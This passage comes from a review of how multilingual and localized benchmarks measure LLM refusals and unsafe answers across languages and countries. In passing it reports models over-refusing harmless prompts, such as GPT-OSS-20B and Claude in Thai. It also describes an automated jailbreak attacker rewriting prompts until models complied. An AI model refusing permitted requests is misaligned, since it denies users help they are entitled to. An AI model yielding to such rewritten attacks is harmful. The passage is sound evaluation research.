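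The classifier still separated the pairs well in most languages, including Hindi and Swahili, but in the later layers it was close to chance for Yoruba and Zulu. Models may therefore detect harm without refusing in many languages, but fail to detect it in the languages they handle worst. Machine translation could also have contributed to the near-chance results, because a classifier cannot separate two prompts if the translation lost the words that made one of them harmful.

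### Separate directions for different harms

All of these studies pool their harmful prompts, so they show how a language affects harmful requests in general. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) separated harmful prompts by type but didn't compare languages. They calculated directions for 11 types of refusal. Four concern hate speech, help with crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice. Others have little to do with harm, such as declining a question that is missing information.

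The directions differed between types. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. For separate samples of the same type it was about 0.95 or higher, so chance can't explain the difference. The safety-related types were closer to one another than to the rest. Subject matter may explain part of the remaining differences, because prompts about hate speech and crime use different words.

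Strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect on how often a model refused. With the directions for the four kinds of request at a moderate strength, Llama 3 8B refused 56% to 60% of harmful prompts and 30% to 33% of harmless ones. The directions differed more in the style of refusal they produced, such as whether the model gave a moral judgement or a professional disclaimer.

Joad and colleagues also broke Gemma's activations down into simpler features and listed the 1,000 most associated with each type of refusal. About 880 features were on all 11 lists. This suggests that refusals share a large set of features, while a smaller set depends on the subject or style. Ten of the types shared one pool of harmless prompts, which probably raised the overlap.

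However, the team tested every direction on the same mixed set of prompts. They did not report whether strengthening the hate speech direction affected refusals of hate speech prompts more than refusals of crime prompts, which would test more directly whether the two kinds of refusal have separate mechanisms.

Even if models refuse every hazard by the same final step, they must first recognize the harm, which could be harder for some hazards than others. Zhang and colleagues suggest such a difference when they link their wide gaps for physical harms to earlier work on how models represent nouns. *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (Peng and Søgaard, 2024) tested whether models represent a noun and its translation in matching ways, using 4,397 nouns in English and six other languages. Abstract nouns generally matched better than physical ones. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model,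 the correct English noun was the closest match for 63% of abstract French nouns and 50% of physical ones. For Thai, both figures were about 2%.

This is weak evidence that physical harms are especially difficult. The study used single nouns and older models, and the MultiJail pattern it was meant to explain depends heavily on the car prompt. Peng and Søgaard also attribute their result to word frequency, since the abstract nouns were on average more than three times as common in English Wikipedia, and they note that earlier work had found physical words easier to match. If frequency is the cause, a request about a common object such as a car should carry over well between languages, and one that depends on a rare chemical name or drug slang should carry over poorly, whether or not the harm is physical.

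None of these studies tests hazards separately in several languages. *Minionese* allows for separate harm categories in its analysis but used only "all" and "unknown". A first test could reuse the 572 harmful test prompts that *Low-Resource Safety Failures* has in each language. Sorting them into 16 topics, as Yong and colleagues did with AdvBench, would give about 36 per topic. If harmful prompts in a topic outscore harmless ones 85% of the time, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. That is small enough to show whether a model recognizes weapons requests in Swahili as harmful but barely distinguishes fraud requests from harmless ones.

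## Test sets written or adapted for one country

Most of the evidence so far comes from translated prompts, which can only test harms that the original writers thought of. Someone planning a fraud in Nairobi may well ask about mobile money, which a translated American prompt about Social Security numbers would not cover. Several groups have therefore adapted prompts to local conditions or had local people write them. Measuring the effect of localizing also requires testing the same models on translated prompts in the same language. Three recent studies make some form of that comparison.

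### Adapted prompts in seven African languages

*TukaBench* starts from JailbreakBench, an English set of 100 harmful requests in ten hazard categories. For the first set, translators put these requests into Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, isiXhosa and Yoruba, and kept the Western names and institutions. For the second, native speakers rewrote the English requests for African settings, and translators then adjusted the details for each language, for example by replacing a Nigerian city with a Kenyan one in Swahili. The third set has 343 new requests that people in Nigeria wrote in English without having seen JailbreakBench. Translators localized these too.

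Each set also exists in English, so the language gap can be calculated separately for translated, adapted and locally written prompts. The table shows the published rates averaged across nine models, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Prompts | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, African languages | Gap | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 5.8% | 15.3% | 9.5 | 92.4% | 74.2% | 18.2 |
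| Adapted | 17.0% | 20.5% | 3.5 | 76.0% | 59.3% | 16.7 |
| Written in Nigeria | 22.5% | 20.1% | −2.3 | 69.8% | 56.9% | 13.0 |

*TukaBench* concludes that culturally grounded prompts expose more failures and that translation-only tests underestimate the risk. The unsafe rates support the first conclusion, but adapting the prompts raised them by 11.2 points in English and only 5.2 in the African languages, so the language gap narrowed. It narrowed for eight of the nine models, and the average gap also narrowed when measured as a ratio or in log-odds. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, adaptation raised the English rate from 2% to 17%, while the Yoruba rate fell from 58% to 56%.

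Much of the effect of adaptation is therefore not specific to African languages. Models may know less about African institutions and so miss the harm in any language, or the adapted requests may be easier to answer. According to the paper, they tend to contain more detail than their sources and are not direct equivalents. In its example, a request for help with cheating in online exams became a question about how schools in Uganda cheat in national exams. A journalist might ask the second question, so a model could reasonably treat it as milder.

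The refusal gap narrowed much less than the unsafe gap because adaptation also produced more responses that neither refused nor helped. These rose from 10.5% to 20.2% in the African languages and from 1.8% to 7.0% in English. Under the grader's instructions, this group includes irrelevant, incomplete and evasive responses, not only failures to understand.

Prompt filtering and a different mix of hazards may also have contributed to the reversed gap on the Nigerian prompts. Before translation, the team removed prompts that GPT-5.2 trivially refused. This selects requests that are hard to refuse in English in particular, although the effect may be small, since GPT-5.2 still refused 83.1% of the remaining English prompts. Physical harm and fraud make up 59% of the Nigerian set but are only two of the ten categories in JailbreakBench. If models handle those two hazards differently from the rest,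 the overall gap would change even if localizing had no effect.

Grading adds some uncertainty to all of these gaps. The LLM judge agreed with the majority of three native speakers on 65% of the responses they checked, ranging from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili, and nobody checked its English grades. A grading error that is constant within a language would affect the translated and adapted prompts similarly, so the effect of adaptation is probably more reliable than the size of any one gap.

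Averaged over eight models, refusals of harmless prompts in *TukaBench* also fell, from 48% in English to 40% in six African languages, while off-target responses rose from 13% to 28%. Some of the drop in refusals of harmful prompts may therefore reflect generally poor comprehension of these languages. It is unclear which set of harmful prompts the harmless ones match, because the paper's main text says translators kept the harmless prompts' Western context, while the appendix says translators adapted them.

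### Replacing one phrase at a time

*How I Aligned Your Model*, an October 2026 study of safety-training templates, changes much less of each prompt. A language model replaces the words that make an English request harmful with labelled slots, such as one for an illegal substance. It then translates the template and fills the slots with generic harmful terms, local harmful terms, or harmless terms. A translated prompt and its localized version therefore have the same template and language, although the model may rephrase the text around a local term to keep the grammar natural.

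The evaluation set starts from 200 HarmBench prompts and covers 60 languages. These are the unsafe rates for five open models.

| Model | English original | Translated | Localized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

Apertus-70B looks less safe in other languages than in English when prompts are translated, but safer when they are localized. These averages are not quite comparable, because the localized prompts probably cover a different mix of hazards. The pipeline produced a localized prompt only where a local term suited the template, so only 9,463 of the set's 216,486 prompts are localized. Most countries have local candidates for a slot that names an extremist group, but few or none for one that names a software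 flaw.

A paired test avoids this problem by comparing prompts from the same template. In that test, localizing lowered the unsafe rate for five of seven models on the HarmBench prompts and for six of seven on a second set. In *TukaBench*, adapted prompts instead drew more harmful answers, most likely because the adapters rewrote whole requests, while the template study mostly replaced a phrase. If so, the higher rates in *TukaBench* come more from how the requests changed than from their African settings. A named local group may also be easier to recognize as dangerous than a generic description, which would make the localized templates easier to refuse.

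*How I Aligned Your Model* argues that localized prompts are still useful because they reveal different failures. With the rest of the wording held fixed, local and generic terms produced harmful answers about equally often, but often to different requests. Of the requests that failed with at least one kind of term, only 40% to 45% failed with both. About 45% of the rest failed only with local terms, and about 55% only with generic ones.

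Those 26 are not necessarily failures caused by local content. The study also found that models often answered a template harmfully with some generic terms and safely with others, and that testing a single term per template missed about half of the templates that could fail. Two different sets of generic terms would therefore also give different results. A better measure of what localizing adds would be how much more often results differ between local and generic terms than between two sets of generic terms.

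The study has no localized English prompts, so it can't show whether local terms would have changed the English rates too, as adaptation did in *TukaBench*. The harmless versions show that some models achieve low unsafe rates by refusing too much. GPT-OSS-20B gave almost no harmful answers but refused 31.8% of the harmless HarmBench prompts, compared with 3.2% for Gemma. But human raters agreed that a prompt was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked, so some of these refusals were probably justified.

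### The same answers graded in Urdu

*Pak3H* (Hashmat, Naseem and Raza, 2026) adapts 12,584 question-and-answer pairs into Urdu from BeaverTails, an English safety dataset. Annotators judged that 84% could be translated without changing their content. Another 15% contained Western details that needed Pakistani equivalents, and 2% were so closely tied to Western settings that they needed a second attempt at adaptation. A safety classifier labelled 74.1% of the English pairs unsafe, compared with 88.7% of the edited Urdu pairs and 93.1% of the pairs in a raw machine translation.

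Hashmat and colleagues report that the classifier graded the dataset's existing answers in both languages. No model wrote new answers to the harmful questions in Urdu, so the increase can't measure how models respond to them. The researchers nevertheless interpret the increase as a sign that models' safety training breaks down on regional risks.

Localizing also can't explain most of the 14.6-point rise in the unsafe rate from English to Urdu. If the pairs that needed adaptation had the same unsafe rate in English as the rest, about 26% of them, or roughly 526, would have been safe in English. Even if all of these became unsafe in Urdu, the overall rate would rise by only about 4 points. The rest of the rise must come from pairs with unchanged content, which suggests a problem with the classifier or the translation.

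The paper supports its use of the classifier with a human check of 300 Urdu pairs and their English counterparts. The classifier's labels matched human judgments on 88% of the Urdu pairs and 92% of the English ones. If the checked pairs are typical, these disagreements mean the true unsafe rate could be anywhere from 66% to 82% in English and from 77% to 100% in Urdu. The ranges overlap, so people might have found no difference between the languages.

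Another part of *Pak3H* did collect new answers, to ordinary harmless requests. An LLM judge compared the models' answers with reference answers in the same language. Llama-3-70B's win rate was 5.9 points lower in Urdu than in English on requests that needed only translation, and 14.1 points lower on those adapted to Pakistan. The two other models tested also had larger drops on the adapted requests. Weaker local knowledge could also make answers to harmful requests less useful, so a localized prompt might get a lower unsafe rate even if the model is no more likely to refuse.

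### Whether localizing affects some hazards more than others

These results don't show whether localizing affects all hazards in the same way. *TukaBench* and *Pak3H* don't report results by hazard, and the template study's main results combine the hazards.

The prompts in *TukaBench* have published category labels, so its results could be broken down by type of harm, but the estimates would be very imprecise. An even split of the 100 adapted prompts gives ten per category, so the 11-point rise in English amounts to about one extra harmful answer per category. With ten prompts and a true unsafe rate of 17%, the standard error of a single category's rate is about 12 points. The Nigerian set would allow better estimates for physical harm (115 prompts) and fraud (87), but it has only ten prompts on privacy and three on economic harm.

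These counts suggest which hazards are easiest for writers to localize, though they don't measure how models respond. The Nigerian writers found many local forms of physical harm and fraud, including mob justice, mobile money scams and pension scams. *TukaBench* attributes its shortage of economic harm prompts partly to the difficulty of finding examples distinctive to Africa.

Localizing prompts may affect some hazards more than others, partly because hazards differ in how much local knowledge they require. Useful help with a pension scam requires knowledge of the country's pension system, while help with an assault depends much less on the country. Localizing could therefore lower the unsafe rate more for fraud than for violence if models lack information about local institutions. It could also raise the unsafe rate for fraud if models fail to detect the scam. A study would need translated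 and adapted versions of the same prompts, with at least 100 per hazard, to test this.

### Sets that combine translated and local prompts

LinguaSafe, which Ning and colleagues built, is much larger, with 45,000 items in 12 languages, and does report results by hazard. Some items are translations, some are localized prompts, and others come from forums and social media in the target language. The published vulnerability score averages the unsafe rate of a model's responses with a measure from a multiple-choice test in which the model has to pick out unsafe prompts. A high score can therefore mean that a model recognizes harm poorly, gives harmful answers, or both.

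The table gives these scores for five broad hazards, averaged over the 12 languages. Lower is safer.

| Hazard | Average of nine models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 29.4 | 24.8 | 6.6 |
| Crime | 28.5 | 20.7 | 17.1 |
| Explicit content | 28.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| Harm and misuse | 27.9 | 20.7 | 13.2 |
| Privacy and property | 26.9 | 19.9 | 1.8 |

The hazards differ by only 2.5 points on average but by more than 19 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's scores also range from 5.9 in Thai to 28.3 in Hungarian, with English at 14.0. Thai and Hungarian are both medium-resource languages in this classification, so the amount of training text probably doesn't explain the gap. Claude refused or flagged many harmless prompts in Thai, which may partly explain its low score there.

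Ning and colleagues chart results by hazard and language for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, and report that differences between languages depend strongly on the hazard. The cause is unclear because the test items also differ between languages, and they don't report separate scores for translated, localized and native items. If fairness items came mostly from forums in one language and mostly from translation in another, the fairness gap could reflect where the items came from.

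The rules for building the set could also make some languages look less safe. People localizing an English prompt were allowed to make it more severe but not milder, so the localized prompts may be harsher on average than their English sources. For the native items, the team used two safety classifiers to select harmful text. A local insult that neither classifier recognized could have been left out, although such insults are among the main reasons for collecting native text.

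Each item has a severity label. Comparing only items with the same label would reduce differences in difficulty, provided that annotators in each language apply the labels in the same way, which surveys of perceived harm can test. Translation errors also create differences. Reviewers still found errors in 12% of a sample of localized Bengali prompts and 3% of the Malay ones.

The Aya red-teaming set uses a different kind of label. People wrote its harmful prompts directly in eight languages and marked each harm as global or local, according to *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Researchers can then compare global and local harms within one language, using the same model and grader. But if local prompts get more harmful answers, the model may be worse at recognizing local harms, or the writers may have worded those prompts less plainly. Hate speech could also have more local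 prompts than weapons does, so a difference between global and local harms could look like a difference between hazards.

Do-Not-Answer is an English set of questions that a safe model should decline. Its Chinese, Arabic and Kazakh-Russian versions add regional questions to the translated ones. Like XSafety's adapted prompts, these regional questions should not count toward the language gap, because a language with harder regional questions would appear to have a wider gap.

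### What a locally written prompt cannot separate

XL-SafetyBench, by Choi and colleagues, has the most local coverage. It covers ten countries, with one language for each: the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Every country has the same five hazard categories, divided into 25 shared subcategories and 25 specific to that country. Prompts in the shared subcategories also contain local details, so the benchmark has no plain translations to compare them with. A language model proposed the subcategories and wrote the prompts, and two native speakers per country chose which subcategories and basic requests to keep.

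One South Korean subcategory covers fraud involving *jeonse*, a rental system in which a tenant pays the landlord a large deposit instead of monthly rent. Dishonest landlords can exploit this system to steal the deposit. A translated American test set would be very unlikely to include this kind of fraud because American renting has no close equivalent.

Suppose a model gives harmful help on 30% of *jeonse* prompts in Korean and 10% of American rental fraud prompts in English. The difference could come from the Korean language, the model's unfamiliarity with *jeonse*, or the *jeonse* prompts being harder to refuse. Testing each set of prompts in the other language helps distinguish these explanations.

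| Prompt | If content is mainly responsible | If language is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| American fraud, English | 10% | 10% |
| American fraud, Korean | 12% | 28% |
| *Jeonse* fraud, English | 28% | 12% |
| *Jeonse* fraud, Korean | 30% | 30% |

The first and last rows are identical in both cases, and a set of locally written prompts provides only those two. Adding the middle rows gives the four-version design that ROK-FORTRESS uses. This design separates the effect of language from the effect of content, but it can't show whether a content effect comes from an unfamiliar institution or a harder request. Without the middle rows, comparisons between hazards can also mislead. If local writers change fraud prompts a great deal and weapons prompts very little, fraud could seem to have a much wider language gap even though language affects both equally.

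XL-SafetyBench's results vary widely by country and model. Choi and colleagues tested 37 models, including ten large international ones. The table gives unsafe rates for four countries.

| Country | Average of ten models | GPT-5.4 | Grok-4.20 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.5% | 40.4% | 3.1% | 94.0% |
| Türkiye | 39.1% | 33.8% | 31.3% | 96.2% |
| South Korea | 52.8% | 45.3% | 38.9% | 97.8% |
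| United Arab Emirates | 57.0% | 63.8% | 26.2% | 68.7% |

The United States has the lowest average, but GPT-5.4 did better on the Turkish prompts, and Llama-4-Maverick did best on those from the Emirates. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that these results can't separate the effect of country from that of language.

The way the benchmark disguises its prompts also makes the comparison harder. An automated attacker rewrote each basic request until one of three test models gave a harmful answer, and the benchmark kept only the successful versions. If those models were easier to jailbreak in Arabic than in English, weaker disguises could have succeeded in Arabic. Other models would then be more likely to refuse the Arabic prompts, which would hide part of the gap.

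A second part of XL-SafetyBench does change the language while keeping the content the same. It tests whether models notice a local taboo in an otherwise harmless request, such as a plan to give chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where they are associated with death. For non-European languages, models noticed these taboos more often when prompted in English than in the local language, while for European languages they noticed them less often in English. Language therefore has an effect separate from content, though this test measures cultural awareness rather than refusal.

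Detection also depended on how prominent the taboo was. The ten international models detected 83.2% of the problems when a short question centred on them, but only 49.9% when the same problems were details in longer tasks. A model can therefore have information about a local taboo and still fail to apply it, so training on more local facts would not necessarily fix this.

### Local models that fail to engage

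The other 27 models in XL-SafetyBench come from developers focused on one of the countries or its language. Some had low unsafe rates. To check whether local training had made them safer, Choi and colleagues counted irrelevant or incoherent responses separately, as other studies do with invalid responses. Of the seven local models with unsafe rates below 35%, four gave more of these responses than refusals.

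Across all 27 models, the correlation between the unsafe rate and the rate of irrelevant or incoherent responses was −0.81. Part of this is arithmetic, because a response can't fall into both groups. But other evidence suggests that some of these models lacked the ability to respond. Two of those with the lowest unsafe rates, the French-English CroissantLLM and the Turkish Kumru-2B, scored close to chance on a multilingual test of general knowledge. The ten international models gave almost no irrelevant or incoherent responses, so this problem can't explain their differences between countries.

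CroissantLLM's unsafe rate of 8.0% also excludes 100 of the 450 prompts, mostly because they were too long for the model to process. The rate corresponds to about 28 harmful answers to the other 350 prompts. If all 100 missing answers had been harmful too, the rate would have been about 28%. If prompts for some hazards tend to be longer, excluding the long ones would also change the mix of hazards in the score.

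## Whether people in different countries agree on what is harmful

An unsafe rate depends on which answers count as harmful. If people in Vietnam and the United States disagree about that, part of a measured gap between Vietnamese and English may come from the labels instead of the model. And if they disagree more about drugs than about fraud, the labels alone could make the gap look wider for one than for the other.

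### How eight countries rank harmful content

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam about 66 kinds of content that platforms restrict. Each person saw a random half of the 66 kinds and imagined coming across an example of each on Facebook. They then said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it at once. The researchers rescaled each person's answers to the same range, averaged the two sums, and ranked the 66 kinds in each country.

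The study used money to measure harm because a five-point scale limits how far apart ratings can be. When Americans rated how upsetting the content was on that scale, child exploitation imagery scored only 1.9 times as high as clickbait, compared with 15 times as high in money.

The countries' rankings are fairly similar overall, although no two are the same and the paper stresses the disagreement. On a scale where 1 means the same order, the correlation between two countries' rankings averages 0.76 and ranges from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines). The paper sorts the countries into five clusters, such as the United States with Brazil, but these are loose. The Philippine ranking, for example, correlates above 0.8 with those of four countries outside its cluster.

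The countries differ more on some topics than on others. For eight of the paper's nine topics, the table gives the median rank, where 1 is the most severe.

| Topic | Country that ranked it most severe | Country that ranked it least severe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform abuse and spam | Indonesia and Vietnam, 56.5 | Egypt and Turkey, 61.5 | 5 |
| Financial harm, including fraud and privacy | Vietnam, 15 | Egypt, 22 | 7 |
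| Harm to vulnerable groups, such as children | United States, 5.5 | Egypt, 18.5 | 13 |
| Self-harm | Indonesia, 23.5 | Vietnam, 40.5 | 17 |
| Sexual content | Egypt, 21.5 | Vietnam, 43.5 | 22 |
| Violence | United States, 23 | Philippines, 46 | 23 |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs | Vietnam, 23 | Egypt, 48.5 | 25.5 |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | Egypt, 15 | Turkey, 42 | 27 |

Jiang and colleagues found that countries agreed most about the kinds of content at the top and bottom of the list and least about those in the middle. Averaging ranks makes some pattern like this unavoidable. Content can average close to first place only if every country ranks it near the top, but content that averages 33rd could be first in one country and last in another.

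Sampling error explains little of the disagreement. When kinds of content are ranked by average severity, the average rises by about 1.5% from one rank to the next in India and by about 3% in Vietnam. A 10% error in an average would therefore move a kind of content by about six places in India and three in Vietnam, but some kinds differ by more than 40 places between countries.

Translation is harder to rule out as a cause of differences between countries. Respondents in each country answered in one language, so if a scenario became milder in Indonesian, the result would look like a difference of opinion in Indonesia. The survey and the benchmarks share this problem, because translated items may not measure the same thing in each language.

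A severity ranking also doesn't establish what a chatbot should refuse. MLCommons notes that many safety datasets have only two labels, violating and non-violating. People in two countries could rank cannabis sales 40 places apart and still both want a model to refuse to help with them. They could also rank everything alike but want models to start refusing at different levels of severity.

### The same English posts labelled in five countries

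*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) avoided the translation problem by using only English posts. Its dataset, CREHate, consists of 980 posts from an existing, mostly North American collection and 150 each from Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Africa, for a total of 1,580. Five people in each of those four countries and five in the United States labelled every post as hateful or not, and the majority view in each country became that country's label.

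All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. They split four to one on another 25.5% and three to two on the rest. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the United Kingdom.

Most of this disagreement would arise even if nationality made no difference. Pairs of five-person groups drawn at random from all the annotators agreed on about 81% of posts. The average for pairs of countries was only 2 points lower, but the figure for Singapore and South Africa was 7 points lower, a gap far too large to be chance. The random groups mixed nationalities, so this comparison probably understates the effect of country somewhat.

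A small difference between countries can still bias a benchmark if it runs in one direction. In eight of the ten pairs of countries, annotators from one country labelled significantly more posts hateful than annotators from the other. If a benchmark used labels like these, identical responses would have different unsafe rates in the two countries.

The posts were also harder to classify than most. The team found the local ones by searching for words used against particular groups, and chose them so that 40% to 48% were hateful in a preliminary check. Two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 disputed posts and attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common single reason. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what a post meant rather than whether hatred is acceptable.

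Language models agreed more with annotators from some countries than from others. GPT-4 matched the American labels on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean ones on 74.7%. Asking it whether a post was hateful in Singapore did not improve its agreement with the Singaporean labels (73.3%). The gap remained on posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed: GPT-4 matched 95.3% of these labels for the United States and 87.1% for Singapore. An LLM judge like this would apply something closer to an American standard in every country, in addition to making its ordinary errors. The model dates from late 2023, and newer ones may do better.

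### Disagreement within one country

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports judgements of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. These are closer to what safety benchmarks grade. For 350 of the conversations, the paper uses ratings from 104 Americans, each of whom judged every conversation on 16 safety questions. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict was unsafe. Safety experts who write rating guidelines labelled the same conversations.

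The experts disagreed with the majority of the raters on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, only the experts said the response was unsafe, and in 4%, only the raters did, so the experts' unsafe rate was 26 points higher. If a benchmark used experts like these for English and ordinary users for Bengali, Bengali responses could look much safer even if the model were equally safe in both languages.

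The second part of DICES has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India. Researchers could use it to test directly whether raters in the two countries judge chatbots differently, but the paper concentrates on the American set and reports no such comparison.

Other work also finds large differences within a country. In CREHate, labels differed significantly by race, gender and education as well as by country. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a study in which the annotators with the most racist views were the least inclined to call abuse of Black people toxic. If a benchmark has only five annotators per language, an apparent difference between two cultures may therefore be a difference between the individual annotators.

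### Which definitions depend on place

One way to predict where people will disagree is to ask what determines whether an answer is harmful. The sorting in this table is based on reasoning rather than data.

| What settles the definition | Examples | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Very little that is local | Child sexual abuse, mass-casualty weapons | Small everywhere |
| Local law | Cannabis, gambling, defamation, blasphemy, political speech | Large between countries, smaller within one |
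| Social meaning | Insults, hate, sexual content | Large both between and within countries |

Jiang and colleagues' survey allows a partial test. For each kind of content, they took the difference between its most severe and least severe rank in the eight countries. Eighteen of the 66 kinds had a difference of at least 33 places, including these:

- sexualization of minors: 45
- depictions of self-injury: 45
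- marijuana sales: 43
- adult sexual activity: 43
- sexually explicit language: 43
- sales of endangered species: 41
- voter fraud: 39
- firearm sales: 36

Marijuana fits the prediction about local law. By another measure, the standard deviation of its ranks, countries disagreed about it more than about anything else. Vietnam and Indonesia considered it relatively severe, while the United States and Brazil did not. The paper also mentions Holocaust denial, which platforms have a legal duty to remove only in some countries, including Austria and Germany. But the law doesn't explain every difference, because voter fraud and the sale of endangered species are illegal in most countries, and countries still differ widely on how severe they are. The paper doesn't report differences for gambling, defamation or blasphemy, so that part of the sorting remains untested.

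Sexual content fits the prediction about social meaning, but hate speech doesn't seem to, since none of the survey's kinds of hate speech is among the 18. This is probably because the survey described hate speech bluntly, as in a scenario where a post called people from a certain country insects. CREHate used real posts, many sarcastic or dependent on local knowledge, and found much more disagreement. People may agree that hate speech is serious but disagree about which posts are hate speech, and building a benchmark requires agreement on the posts.

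The results for child sexual abuse are mixed. Every country ranked at least one harm to vulnerable groups among the six most severe kinds, but the sexualization of minors tied for the widest difference between countries. Vietnam and Indonesia ranked it, and child nudity, as less severe than other countries did. Jiang and colleagues deliberately offer no explanation and warn against cultural stereotypes. Translation could be responsible, or people may have imagined different examples. Even though the central cases are clear, the boundary is not. For example, Facebook once removed a famous photograph of children fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam because it counted as child nudity.

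The survey has almost no evidence on mass-casualty weapons. The closest topic, mass-scale harm, has the widest spread in the first table, but it combines 13 kinds of content, from terrorism to the sale of human organs. Financial harm, which the sorting leaves out, has one of the narrowest spreads. On this evidence, fraud and privacy belong with the hazards that depend little on place, even though some frauds exist only in certain countries.

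The sorting works better for single prompts than for whole hazard categories, because a category such as drugs can contain both questions about cannabis, where the answer depends on local law, and questions about fentanyl dealing, where local law makes little difference.

### How AILuminate and BabelSafe define hazards

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, applies the same rules in every language. Ghosh and colleagues describe those rules as a minimum for all regions, which providers may exceed. They also say that the standard is not adapted to individual regions and that its writers wrote it in American English, following American cultural norms. The standard had no public comment period.

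Some of the definitions give a single answer to questions on which countries differ. Child sexual exploitation covers anyone under 18, whatever the local age of consent. A response counts as defamation only if it is verifiably false and likely to harm the reputation of a living person. True statements are always acceptable, although in South Korea a true statement can be criminal defamation. False statements about someone who has been dead for at least 25 years are also acceptable, but there is no rule for people who died more recently. Demeaning people for their political affiliation does not count as hate. The definitions do not mention gambling or blasphemy.

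Other definitions refer to the law without saying which country's. The definition of drug crimes includes "unlawfully creating or using regulated substances", and the one for violent crimes covers unlawful violence. An annotator who follows the same written rule in every language must still decide which country's law applies.

AILuminate has been slower to reach other languages than planned. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) announced the French version and said that Chinese and Hindi would follow that year. In June 2026, MLCommons still listed both as in development. MLCommons has changed its approach for its newer tests with pictures and text, whose 12 hazard categories "are being adapted, not merely translated, for each region" (MLCommons, *AILuminate Multimodal*). It planned to first release these tests to researchers in summer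 2026.

*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from regional rules instead. Its benchmark appears to be the one Lemofouet and colleagues call ML-Bench. It draws on 17 regulatory documents from 13 jurisdictions, with one jurisdiction for each language setting. GPT-5 extracts the prohibitions from each document in its original language and sorts them into risk categories. Language models then write requests that break each rule and similar requests that comply with it. Five models are given the rule and label each request, and the team keeps only the requests on which at least four agree. In a sample, human annotators agreed with 81.6% of the labels.

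This approach is local, but most of the regulations concern AI rather than drugs, speech or sex. They include the EU AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, draft bills from Brazil and Turkey, and an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Many of the rules give developers duties, such as keeping records or having a product assessed before sale. BabelSafe can test whether a safety filter detects a plan to avoid human oversight, but it provides little information about where cannabis or blasphemy is legal.

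Its categories also differ for reasons unrelated to local standards. The published lists contain 50 rules for Brazil and ten for Turkey, because the documents vary in length and detail. The Italian and Spanish settings both use the EU AI Act, but the Italian version produced 45 rules in 13 categories and the Spanish version 40 rules in nine. Zhao and colleagues repeated the extraction five times in each of five languages and found that 98.6% of the rules kept their meaning. These repetitions are good evidence that the method is stable within a language, but they don't test whether the same law yields the same rules in two languages.

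BabelSafe shows that a grader can apply a written rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each request, caught 72% of the violations in the set's subtler requests. Llama Guard 3 8B, which used its own fixed categories and received no rule, caught 3%. This is not a fair comparison of safety, because Llama Guard was not built to detect breaches of AI regulation. But it suggests that local grading is technically possible once someone has written down the rules.

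### Two labels for one answer about cannabis

An adult in Montreal can legally buy cannabis from a government shop, but buying it in Paris is a crime. Suppose a model follows local law when it knows where the user is, and otherwise explains where cannabis is legal and how to buy it there. The table compares a rubric that treats cannabis as illegal everywhere with one that follows local law.

| User's location and language | Model's response | Single rubric | Local law |
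|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, English | Declines to help | Safe | Safe |
| Montreal, French | Explains where to buy | Unsafe | Safe |
| Paris, French | Declines to help | Safe | Safe |
| Not stated, French | Explains where to buy | Unsafe | Depends on the country |

Suppose a benchmark has 100 drug prompts in each language, 20 of them about buying cannabis. The English prompts mention Houston, where buying it is illegal, and the French prompts mention Montreal, where it is legal. The model refuses everything except the 20 legal purchases. A single rubric that counts any help with buying cannabis as unsafe gives an unsafe rate of 0% in English and 20% in French. If the model refuses every weapons request in both languages, the benchmark shows a language-by-hazard interaction of 20 points. Under a rubric based on local law, the interaction is zero, because the model applied the same rule in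 both languages, refusing illegal purchases and allowing legal ones.

A rubric can also hide real failures. If it is based on Canadian law, a French response that helps someone buy cannabis in Paris would count as safe, even though cannabis is illegal there.

AILuminate's wording doesn't determine whether the response in the last row of the table is safe. Its guidance is to assume benign intent when content is truly ambiguous, which favours calling the response safe. But an annotator in Paris may consider it unambiguously harmful, while one in Montreal may consider it acceptable.

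### One standard or many

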